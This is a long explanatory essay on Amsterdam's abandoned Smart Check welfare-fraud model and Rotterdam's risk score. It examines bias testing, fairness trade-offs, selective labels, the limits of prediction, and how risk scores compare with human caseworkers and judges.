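The city ran the same test on its existing process and found nearly the reverse pattern. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports still judged the first model to be more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

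The finding on nationality is odd. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that if caseworkers made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a model trained on their cases could learn to flag that group more often. Here the caseworkers apparently made fewer wrong flags against non-Dutch applicants, yet the model trained on the city's investigations made more.

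One possible reason is that the test could not detect every kind of bias. A flag counted as wrong only if city staff later concluded that there had been nothing to investigate. If those staff confirmed suspicions against migrants more readily, some wrong flags would have been recorded as correct, making the caseworkers look fairer than they were. The model would also have learned from those records. The city admitted that its labels were subjective, but nobody has shown that they were biased against migrants.

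### What reweighting changed

The project team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they couldn't correct the bias. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the opposite among cases not worth investigating. They corrected only for nationality.

On past applications, this made the false positive shares almost equal between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who joined at this point and managed the pilot, took the nearly equal shares as grounds to go ahead. The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

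The correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which is unavoidable when groups differ in how often there is something to find. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap. New weights change what the model learns from every fact, including housing and income, so a correction for one group can change the results for any other group whose circumstances differ from the average. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

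Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had warned officials of a similar problem in a letter. He argued that reweighting might reduce the average bias against migrants while the model remained unfair to migrant women, and that unfairness to such combined groups would be hard to detect. A team can test only the groups it thinks of, and each characteristic added to a combination leaves fewer people to test.

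### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its errors were also unequal again, this time in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

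The city's summary on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is much more favorable. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. If investigations rose and the share that turned something up stayed about the same, needless investigations must have risen too. The city may have counted only the cases that an employee still considered suspicious after checking the flag, or it may have meant the share of false positives rather than their number. It is impossible to tell without the city's figures. Lighthouse Reports at least explains how it arrived at its results, so its account deserves more weight.

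It is also unclear what the pilot compared. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which also worked on that story, says in its technical account that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's published procedure may explain the confusion, since it had people look at both flagged and unflagged applications, but only after the model had sorted them. If the pilot followed this procedure, the claim that the model was no better than caseworkers compares applications from 2023 with earlier ones, and the applicants may have differed.

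### Why the errors changed direction

Lighthouse Reports blames the excess of flags on the threshold, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of new applications were, and that the cases were otherwise alike. In the training data, a score at the threshold of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The base-rate odds were 1 in the training data and 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, among new applications, so adjusting for the new population means multiplying 1.27 by 0.075, which gives odds of about 0.096. An application just above the threshold would therefore have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, rather than 56%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

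The real numbers will differ, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and the true share is unknown. Even so, a higher threshold would clearly have reduced the number of flags, though not necessarily the differences between groups.

A change in the population could explain the reversal for nationality. The developers had chosen the weights to offset a difference between Western and non-Western cases in the old investigations. If that difference was smaller among the 2023 applicants, the same weights would have overcorrected and shifted errors to Dutch applicants. This does not explain the reversal for women, because the team had not reweighted by gender.

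The labels may have changed as well. Experts judged the flags in the earlier test, when their answers had no consequences for applicants, whereas employees judged them in the pilot while handling real cases. If the employees applied a different standard, for example by approving women's applications more readily after a check, the recorded number of wrong flags on women would have risen without any change in the model. The pilot model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had. Perhaps these groups' paperwork more often looked suspicious for innocent reasons, to both caseworkers and the model, but nobody has tested this.

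The difference between men and women could also be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, or about 22% more women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would occur in about one pilot in six. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in only about one pilot in thirty. The evidence for a bias against women is therefore weak to moderate, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged.

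The pilot shows that a model can pass a bias test on past applications and fail the same test on new ones a year or two later. An agency that stopped testing after the reweighting would have gone on believing its model was fair. Amsterdam tried one method, for one characteristic, with a threshold that was probably much too low, so the pilot doesn't show that retraining fails in general. A team that reweighted the cases, adjusted the scores to the real base rate and then ran the pilot might have had a different result.

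### The decision to stop

Members of the project team wanted to keep testing and refining the model for "a period of 12 months", as de Koning put it. At the pilot's pace, that would have roughly quadrupled the number of applications. A gap of the same relative size as in the example with 80 and 98 wrong flags would then have arisen by chance only about once in 200 trials, so the team could have learned whether the bias was real. But more people would have faced investigation by a model that its own makers suspected of discriminating. A silent trial would have avoided this. In such a trial, the model scores each application, but caseworkers make the selection without seeing the score, and researchers later compare the scores with the caseworkers' selections.

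The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare policy, had opposed the project long before there were any results. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022 the council asked them to stop. It considered age a discriminatory risk factor, objected to the lack of democratic control, and called the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers responded by removing age and some other variables, although the council had asked for the model to be abandoned altogether. De Koning doubted that anything would have persuaded the council's members because he thought they were too afraid of another scandal.

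They had reason to be, because between 2005 and 2019 the national tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Council member Anke van der Vliet did not regard the caseworkers as the fair alternative, and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

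De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project. He argued that using the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify that risk. He also doubted whether a city should use such a model at all on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants, an objection that testing could not resolve. The pilot considerably strengthened his point about need, because the model found errors no more often than caseworkers did and so offered little benefit to weigh against any risk of discrimination.

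Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

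Certainty was an impossible standard, because no trial can prove that the difference between groups is zero. A larger trial can only narrow the range where the difference probably lies. The caseworkers had already failed the same test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, and noted that the city had made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers.

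Their objection to the city's stated reason is sound. If measured bias disqualifies the model, measured bias among caseworkers should at least oblige the city to do something about it. Stopping the live use of the model was still reasonable, because the pilot subjected more people to investigation and gave no reliable sign that the model's errors were fewer or more evenly spread than the caseworkers'. Stopping the measurements as well was a mistake, because the city then could not find out which process was fairer.

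### The missing report on caseworkers

Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had postponed it several times by June 2025.

In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, Groot Wassink conceded that the city could not prevent bias entirely, since everyone has some. He listed the existing safeguards: a second official checks every decision on an application, staff can take training in dealing with differences, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. He then announced a pilot in which enforcement staff would keep checking cases that had raised suspicion and also check some at random.

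That is a better design than the city's first test of its caseworkers. Checks on suspicious cases show whom caseworkers wrongly flag, but random checks also show whom they overlook and how often each group's cases contain an error. If random checks found errors equally often among men and women while caseworkers flagged women more, the extra flags would be hard to justify. But random sampling requires many checks. If 7% of cases contain an error, 500 random checks would find about 35, too few to compare any groups except the largest, and about 465 people would have undergone a needless check.

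The city does not appear to have published the results of the random checks or the promised report by early October 2026. Bodaar has ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again, so caseworkers still choose whom to investigate. The city made the most recent public measurement of their errors to see whether an algorithm could do better.

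## Faults that retraining leaves in place

When Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly closed on one measure of wrongful flagging but widened on another. Better retraining could not have removed this conflict, because it is mathematical and applies to caseworkers' decisions as much as to a model's. Retraining also cannot recover outcomes that nobody recorded, or enable a model to predict events that the records give no sign of.

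### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

A tool's false positive rate depends partly on how common the problem is. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p (the base rate) have the problem. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the tool catches, so the tool makes TPR × p × N correct flags. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flags that are wrong, so there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people with nothing wrong gives the false positive rate (FPR):

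FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses an equivalent equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The manufacturer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when reoffending rates differ that much, equally reliable ratings inevitably have unequal error rates.

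The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for Amsterdam's first model, with the base rates and true positive rates they imply, fit the equation:

- Dutch: 0.470 / 0.530 × 0.396 / 0.604 × 0.444 = 0.26
- Non-Dutch: 0.597 / 0.403 × 0.333 / 0.667 × 0.592 = 0.44

The first term, p / (1 − p), is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had made its flags equally reliable for both groups and caught the same share of real cases in each, the false positive rate would still have been 67% higher for non-Dutch applicants. It could have equalised any two of the three measures, but the third would then have differed. With Amsterdam's base rates and some invented targets, the choices look like this:

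| Equal for both groups | Left unequal | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR at 33%, TPR at 50% | FPR | 22% | 37% |
| FPR at 25%, TPR at 50% | FDR | 36% | 25% |
| FDR at 33%, FPR at 25% | TPR | 56% | 34% |

The equation means that the three measures cannot all be equal across groups if base rates differ and the tool catches some real cases but also flags some people wrongly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. It requires that a score of 30%, for example, mean a 30% chance in both groups, that the average score of people with the problem be the same in both groups, and that the average score of people without it also be the same in both. A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is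 perfect.

Reducing bias on one measure does not have to increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports says it always will. Suppose better data had let Amsterdam's model catch 46% of the Dutch cases and 45% of the non-Dutch ones, with 36% and 33% of the flags wrong. The gap in the false discovery rate would have fallen from 6 percentage points to 3, the gap in the false positive rate from 18 to 10, and the gap in the share flagged from 18 to 6. Even without better data, correcting for only one measure can be counterproductive. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that improving one measure often worsened another, but that in a few cases, including the COMPAS data, putting nearly all the weight on one measure made both worse.

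How much the conflict matters in practice depends on how much difference an agency will accept. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested five real datasets and found that, if small differences are acceptable, many models can roughly equalise several measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets with similar results.

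This is a fair reply to the claim that the theorem makes repair pointless, but it is less reassuring for welfare fraud, where base rates are low. Suppose that 2% of one group and 4% of another commit fraud, and that in both groups a tool catches 80% of the fraud and 80% of its flags are wrong. The false positive rates are then 6.5% and 13.3%. This difference of about seven points would pass some of the tolerances that Bell and colleagues consider, which go up to ten points, yet honest people in the second group are about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. An agency looking for rare cases should therefore check the ratio of the two rates as well as the difference.

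These faults don't justify returning the decision to caseworkers. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result holds however the scores are produced, including by people. If Amsterdam's caseworkers had been equally reliable for both groups and caught equal shares of real cases in each, they too would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 67% more often. With a model, however, somebody has to choose the measure in advance and can be asked to defend it.

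An agency that has chosen a fairness criterion must still decide how to meet it. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women. An agency could do it by investigating extra men at random, which would help no woman. Adding more tests does not help either, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, although approximate fairness is possible.

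### Outcomes known only for the cases somebody chose

All these measures assume that the labels are correct. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that used hiring data resampled to give the groups equal base rates. The results looked equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked them against data from an audit study, which tests employers directly.

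Public agencies have a particular reason to distrust their labels. A welfare office learns whether a claim contains an error only if someone investigates it. This gap in the data is the selective labels problem, a term that comes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. An invented example shows what it does. Two groups make errors equally often, but the office investigates group A twice as much, choosing people at random within each group:

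| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with an error in their claim | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations | 200 | 100 |
| Errors found | 20 | 10 |
| Recorded errors as a share of the group | 2% | 1% |

If the developers treat everyone without a recorded error as error-free, the model gives group A twice the risk of group B. If the office then divides the next 300 investigations in proportion to that risk, group A again gets 200 and group B 100. Staff again find 20 errors in group A and 10 in group B, and retraining on these results reproduces the same false difference. This is a feedback loop in which the score affects where staff look and so which errors end up in the data, and more years of such data only make the false pattern look better established.

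The loop can also widen the difference. If the office investigates the 300 people with the highest scores, all of them will come from group A. Staff will find about 30 errors there and none in group B, so the next model will put group B's risk at zero.

Training only on investigated cases would solve the problem in this example, since 20 of 200 and ten of 100 are both 10%, but only because the office picked people at random within each group. Real offices act on tips and suspicions. Rotterdam trained its welfare model, which Lighthouse Reports analysed, on people selected through random checks, anonymous tips, investigations of particular groups and the model itself. If tips uncover fraud more reliably than other methods, and a larger share of the women than of the men were in the data because of a tip, the model will associate being a woman with fraud. Lighthouse Reports had no labels for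 individual cases, so it could not tell whether this happened.

In child protection and criminal justice, the agency's own actions also change the outcome. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely to be readmitted. These patients did better because doctors had sent them to intensive care, so a hospital that trusted the score might have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk. Similarly, when an agency has removed a child from a violent home, the record may show no further harm, but this is little evidence of how dangerous it would be to leave a similar child there.

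The best reply is that an agency can break the loop by choosing some investigations at random. It can then retrain the model, weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example, each investigated person in group A had a one-in-five chance of selection and so counts for five people, while each in group B had a one-in-ten chance and counts for ten. The 20 errors in group A and the ten in group B both become 100, which is correct. Unlike the reweighting that Amsterdam used, this method does not assume that the groups should have equal rates, so it would preserve a real difference between them.

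However, the agency has to know each person's chance of selection, and that chance cannot be zero for anyone. It cannot calculate the chance if a caseworker acted on something that never entered the file, such as a nervous answer on the phone. Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, an office would need to check about 700 people in each group, and roughly 1,200 of those 1,400 people would have no error. If investigators judge one group more harshly once they open a file, a random sample will also contain that bias.

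### Outcomes that the records cannot predict

Even complete and accurate labels would not make every outcome predictable. Suppose that 100 people on probation have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A model that uses only those records must give all 100 the same score. Retraining can correct that score to 30%, but it cannot identify which people will reoffend.

The best-known test of how much records can predict is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The organisers scored the predictions against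 results they had withheld for some of the families, using R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one.

The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship but only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from criminal justice, where Dressel and Farid used a simple formula with two facts about each defendant and nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137.

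In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had been so difficult. They distinguish error caused by having too few cases to learn from, from error that would remain with any number of cases because something important was missing from the data or had not happened yet. Retraining on more families can reduce only the first kind. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a growing body of research suggesting that many aspects of people's lives are hard to predict with any method.

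The Challenge does not prove that risk scores are useless. It tested predictions six years ahead, whereas OxRec predicts one or two years ahead. R² also tends to be low for rare events such as eviction, even when a model ranks people reasonably well. And a fraud model does not have to predict the future, because it looks for errors that a benefit claim already contains. The limits on predicting the future therefore matter much more in probation and child protection than in welfare checks.

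A welfare model can still lack the information it needs, as Rotterdam's did. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank some 30,000 benefit recipients. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It ran each person's record through 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions that ended in a number. Each tree after the first was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the model combined the trees' numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

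The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks had found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of recipients. If the evaluation means that the model found 50% more breaches than random checks, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 breaches instead of 210, and the other 685 or so would have found none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly too harsh, since finding 105 more breaches is of some use to a city, but the gain is small for a model that uses 315 facts about each person on welfare.

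The training data were weak and unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% of the random sample. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important variable, and the tool gave younger people higher scores.

To see what else affected the scores, the journalists made copies of the training data, changed one characteristic for everyone in each copy and ran the model again. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. A profile combining the characteristics of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in that group as the opposite profile. Without the labels, the journalists could not tell whether the model's errors were also unequal. But the model finds so little that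 its benefits do little to justify burdens of this size.

Rotterdam retrained its model every year for four years and changed its selection of variables four times, but the model remained weak and biased. The city suspended the system in 2021, saying it had found bias that it could not eliminate. A larger random sample with more young people might have produced a better model, but nobody has established how much of the weakness came from the sample and how much from the facts themselves.

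The limits of prediction are a reason to be wary of strong claims about a tool and of severe consequences based on its score, but they are not evidence that anyone else predicts better.

### A good answer to the wrong question

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization for reasons beyond poor accuracy. They use the term for systems that predict an individual's future with machine learning and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They argue that the public should regard such systems as illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. The definition covers COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Amsterdam's model falls outside it because it was trained to imitate the judgements of the city's staff about applications.

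"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections. Four concern faults that retraining may reduce but often leaves behind: labels that miss what matters, unrepresentative data, unpredictable outcomes and unequal errors. Two others concern how people respond to a score. People who want to challenge a decision need an explanation, access to their data and someone to hear the appeal, and providing these uses up the savings expected from the tool. People also adapt their answers when they know what raises a score. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be treated roughly to send a message, and most could guess the favourable answer without a lawyer's help.

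The remaining objection, and the most important for an agency considering retraining, is that a prediction estimates what is likely to happen, but the agency needs to know what its own action would change. A student may be likely to leave school because their family is moving to another city, and tutoring will not prevent that. A court that predicts who will miss a hearing can detain those people or help them get to court. A more accurate prediction doesn't show which works better, and it can draw attention away from that question. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a post introducing a working paper on the subject, similarly criticizes the focus on accuracy when a model informs decisions about people.

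Supporters of prediction reply that some decisions require only a prediction. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, a person only has to know if it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem that simple, but fraud checks come fairly close. An investigation will often reveal an error in a claim, so investigators mostly need to know which claims contain errors. In child protection, a caseworker who knows that a child is at risk still has to decide whether a visit, practical help or removal would make the child safer.

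The evidence for the general thesis is uneven. Wang and colleagues tested their seven objections on eight prominent systems, selected partly for the severity of their consequences. They report concrete evidence for six of the seven objections to COMPAS and to the Allegheny tool, but only partial or circumstantial evidence for all seven objections to a life-insurance model. They say technical changes cannot easily remove the flaws, but in one of their eight cases, a health-care score that predicted costs, a new label removed most of the disparity they cite. These doubts do not undermine their demand that developers justify a tool before using it. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

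### When more staff would do more than a better score

An agency that spends money on retraining cannot spend it on caseworkers or services. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Juan Carlos Perdomo concludes that reaching more people does far more good than predicting better when resources are very limited and the model already explains even a small part of the differences between people.

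Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the idea to agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. They define a prediction-access ratio:

PAR = gain from screening more people / gain from better prediction

If the ratio is 2, the agency should expand its capacity unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the model. In their simplest model, need and the prediction errors both follow a bell curve. Suppose an agency wants to find the neediest 2,000 of 10,000 people, has the staff to screen 2,000, and uses a score with an R² of 0.25. Their formula gives these results:

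| | People screened | Needy people found | Others screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 2,000 | about 870 | about 1,130 |
| R² raised to 0.45 | 2,000 | about 1,090 | about 910 |
| Capacity doubled | 4,000 | about 1,380 | about 2,620 |

Doubling the capacity finds about 510 more needy people, while the better score finds about 215 more, a ratio of about 2.4. The researchers call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because improving it matters most when a score explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Most current systems lie in between, explaining about 20%. The researchers found the same pattern in a study of long-term unemployment that used the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers.

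The result depends on the assumption, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues state openly, that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for job counselling but wrong for fraud investigations. If the last column of the table counted people investigated needlessly, doubling the capacity would add nearly 1,500 of them, while the better score would reduce the number by more than 200. An agency that offers help should often hire staff before it retrains the model, but for an agency that investigates people, the same calculation can favour a better score or fewer investigations.

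A public programme may not need to score individuals at all. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites research finding that early warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting each student's risk. In theoretical work, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt find that targeting individuals beats targeting whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

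But a risk score can be worth its cost when the problem is rare, even if the service it directs is purely helpful. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) compares ways of reaching tenants at risk of eviction and includes the cost of sending canvassers to their doors. Few households face eviction, so canvassers who visit everyone in an area waste most of their visits. Targeting the properties with the highest predicted risk reached substantially more households in danger of eviction when the risk was spread across the city.

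Weerts suggests that keeping a model running and employing experts to check it may be so expensive that a welfare office would do better to prevent fraud in the first place. This will vary between offices, and an agency can only find out by weighing the money it would spend on repairing the model against other ways of reaching the same goal.

| Fault | Does retraining reach it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
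| Fairness measures conflict because base rates differ | Better prediction can narrow the gaps but not close them all | Choose which errors to equalise, and give reasons |
| Outcomes are known only for selected cases | Only if the agency knows each person's chance of selection | Investigate a random sample |
| The tool's flags determine its next training data | No, retraining on them continues the loop | Keep some investigations outside the tool's control |
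| The records contain too little information | No, unless the agency adds informative facts or cases | Collect better data, or limit what a score can trigger |
| The score does not show which action would help | No | Test the actions themselves |
| Too few staff or services to act on the score | No | Expand them, if reaching the wrong person does no harm |

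## How well caseworkers decide without a score

A risk score that is wrong about many people may still be better than the officials who would otherwise decide, and an agency can't tell without measuring both. Most of the careful research concerns American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Like caseworkers, these judges predict people's behaviour from a short file and have little time. But a bail hearing is brief, while a probation officer can supervise someone for years, so results from the courts are only a rough guide to welfare, child protection and probation.

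### Why officials' mistakes are hard to count

The selective labels problem that distorts a model's training data also hides officials' mistakes. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court if released.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 80 of those released miss their hearing. The court's records would look the same whether the judge jailed the 200 people most likely to miss it or picked 200 at random from a group in which one in ten would miss it if released.

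Researchers can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones of the same age and criminal record, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that is not in the data, such as a threat shouted in the courtroom. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes the further difficulty that a decision is not a prediction. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may be punishing a serious crime rather than predicting another one.

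### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

The most direct way to check caseworkers' decisions is to have a second team investigate a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. The team is not told what the first caseworker decided, because investigators who know that a colleague was suspicious may search harder.

In the earlier invented example, caseworkers flagged 70 of 1,000 benefit applications, found 10 frauds and missed 20. A real office would not know about the 20. Suppose the second team investigates all 70 flagged applications and a random fifth of the other 930. It finds fraud in 10 of the 70 and in 4 of the 186. Multiplying the 4 by five gives an estimate of 20 missed frauds. Because that estimate rests on only 4 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to nearly 50.

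With enough cases, this method can compare both kinds of mistake between groups. As in Amsterdam, though, it can't detect a prejudice that both teams share. It also works much better for facts that already exist, such as undeclared income, than for future events. A second reading of a child abuse report can show whether the screener followed the rules, but not what would have happened to the child after a different decision.

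### Comparing strict and lenient officials

Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Researchers can therefore use only observed outcomes to compare judges with a model.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. The defendants were assigned to the judges at random, so the two groups should be alike. Of the people the lenient judge released, 162 fail, meaning they miss a hearing or commit a crime. Of those the strict judge released, 128 fail. The researchers now have a model pick the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 failed, the other 800 include 112 who did. Detaining the 100 people the model picked would therefore match the strict judge's release rate with 112 failures instead of 128. The researchers know every outcome because the lenient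 judge released all 900 people.

The comparison cannot cover the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed, so researchers have to make assumptions about them or leave them out. It also fails if a court gives the difficult cases to particular judges. It would fail too in a welfare or probation office that assigned cases by district or gave the hardest ones to its most experienced staff.

### Randomising who sees the score

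An agency can also randomize, case by case, whether the official sees a score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues describe what they believe was the first such trial of a risk score with real judges. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which turns nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history into risk scores. Another formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

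Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what a trial of this kind can reveal. Unnecessary bail is bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, and the number of such people is

unnecessary bail = would behave if released − released and behaved

Nobody knows the first quantity on the right, but randomisation makes it about equal in the two groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's figures from the other's. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 behave and 140 do not. With the score, the judge releases 680, of whom 550 behave and 130 do not. The score has led to ten more unnecessary bail decisions and ten fewer mistaken releases. Researchers still don't know whether the judge working alone set bail unnecessarily for 50 people or for 250.

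The design therefore measures the difference a score makes, but not how often an official is wrong. It also requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw a score, because knowing might change their behaviour.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, since no defendant's case went to the score alone. In the 943 Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, the two compared as follows:

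| | Score recommended release | Score recommended bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the judge and the score agreed, replacing one with the other changes nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues could see what the person did in the 195 cases where the judge released someone against the recommendation. In the other 89 disagreements, nobody knows how the person would have behaved without bail. They could therefore only calculate a range for the difference between the judge's error rate and the score's. The range can still show that the judge was better, if the score's error rate is higher even on the assumption most favourable to it.

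### Accuracy: formulas usually win, but not always

Psychologists had compared experts with formulas for decades before public services used machine learning. The best-known summary, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues called *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of health and human behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than experts who combined the facts in their heads. The formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They were strong mainly at combining facts, and people remained good at collecting them.

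Newer research on offenders supports the same conclusion. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 assessments. Tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and the advantage remained after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. This improves on the earlier evidence, whose quality was unclear according to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of nine reviews.

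A tool can predict better than unaided judgement and still predict poorly. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found that AUCs in the larger independent studies ranged from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.75. Results tended to look better in small studies and in those co-written by the tool's developers. An average advantage across many tools is therefore a weak argument for any particular one.

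Dressel and Farid, who had matched COMPAS with a simple formula, also compared it with untrained people in 2018. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Lin and colleagues objected in 2020 that participants were told after every answer whether they were right, which could have taught them how common reoffending was and which facts mattered. In experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse.

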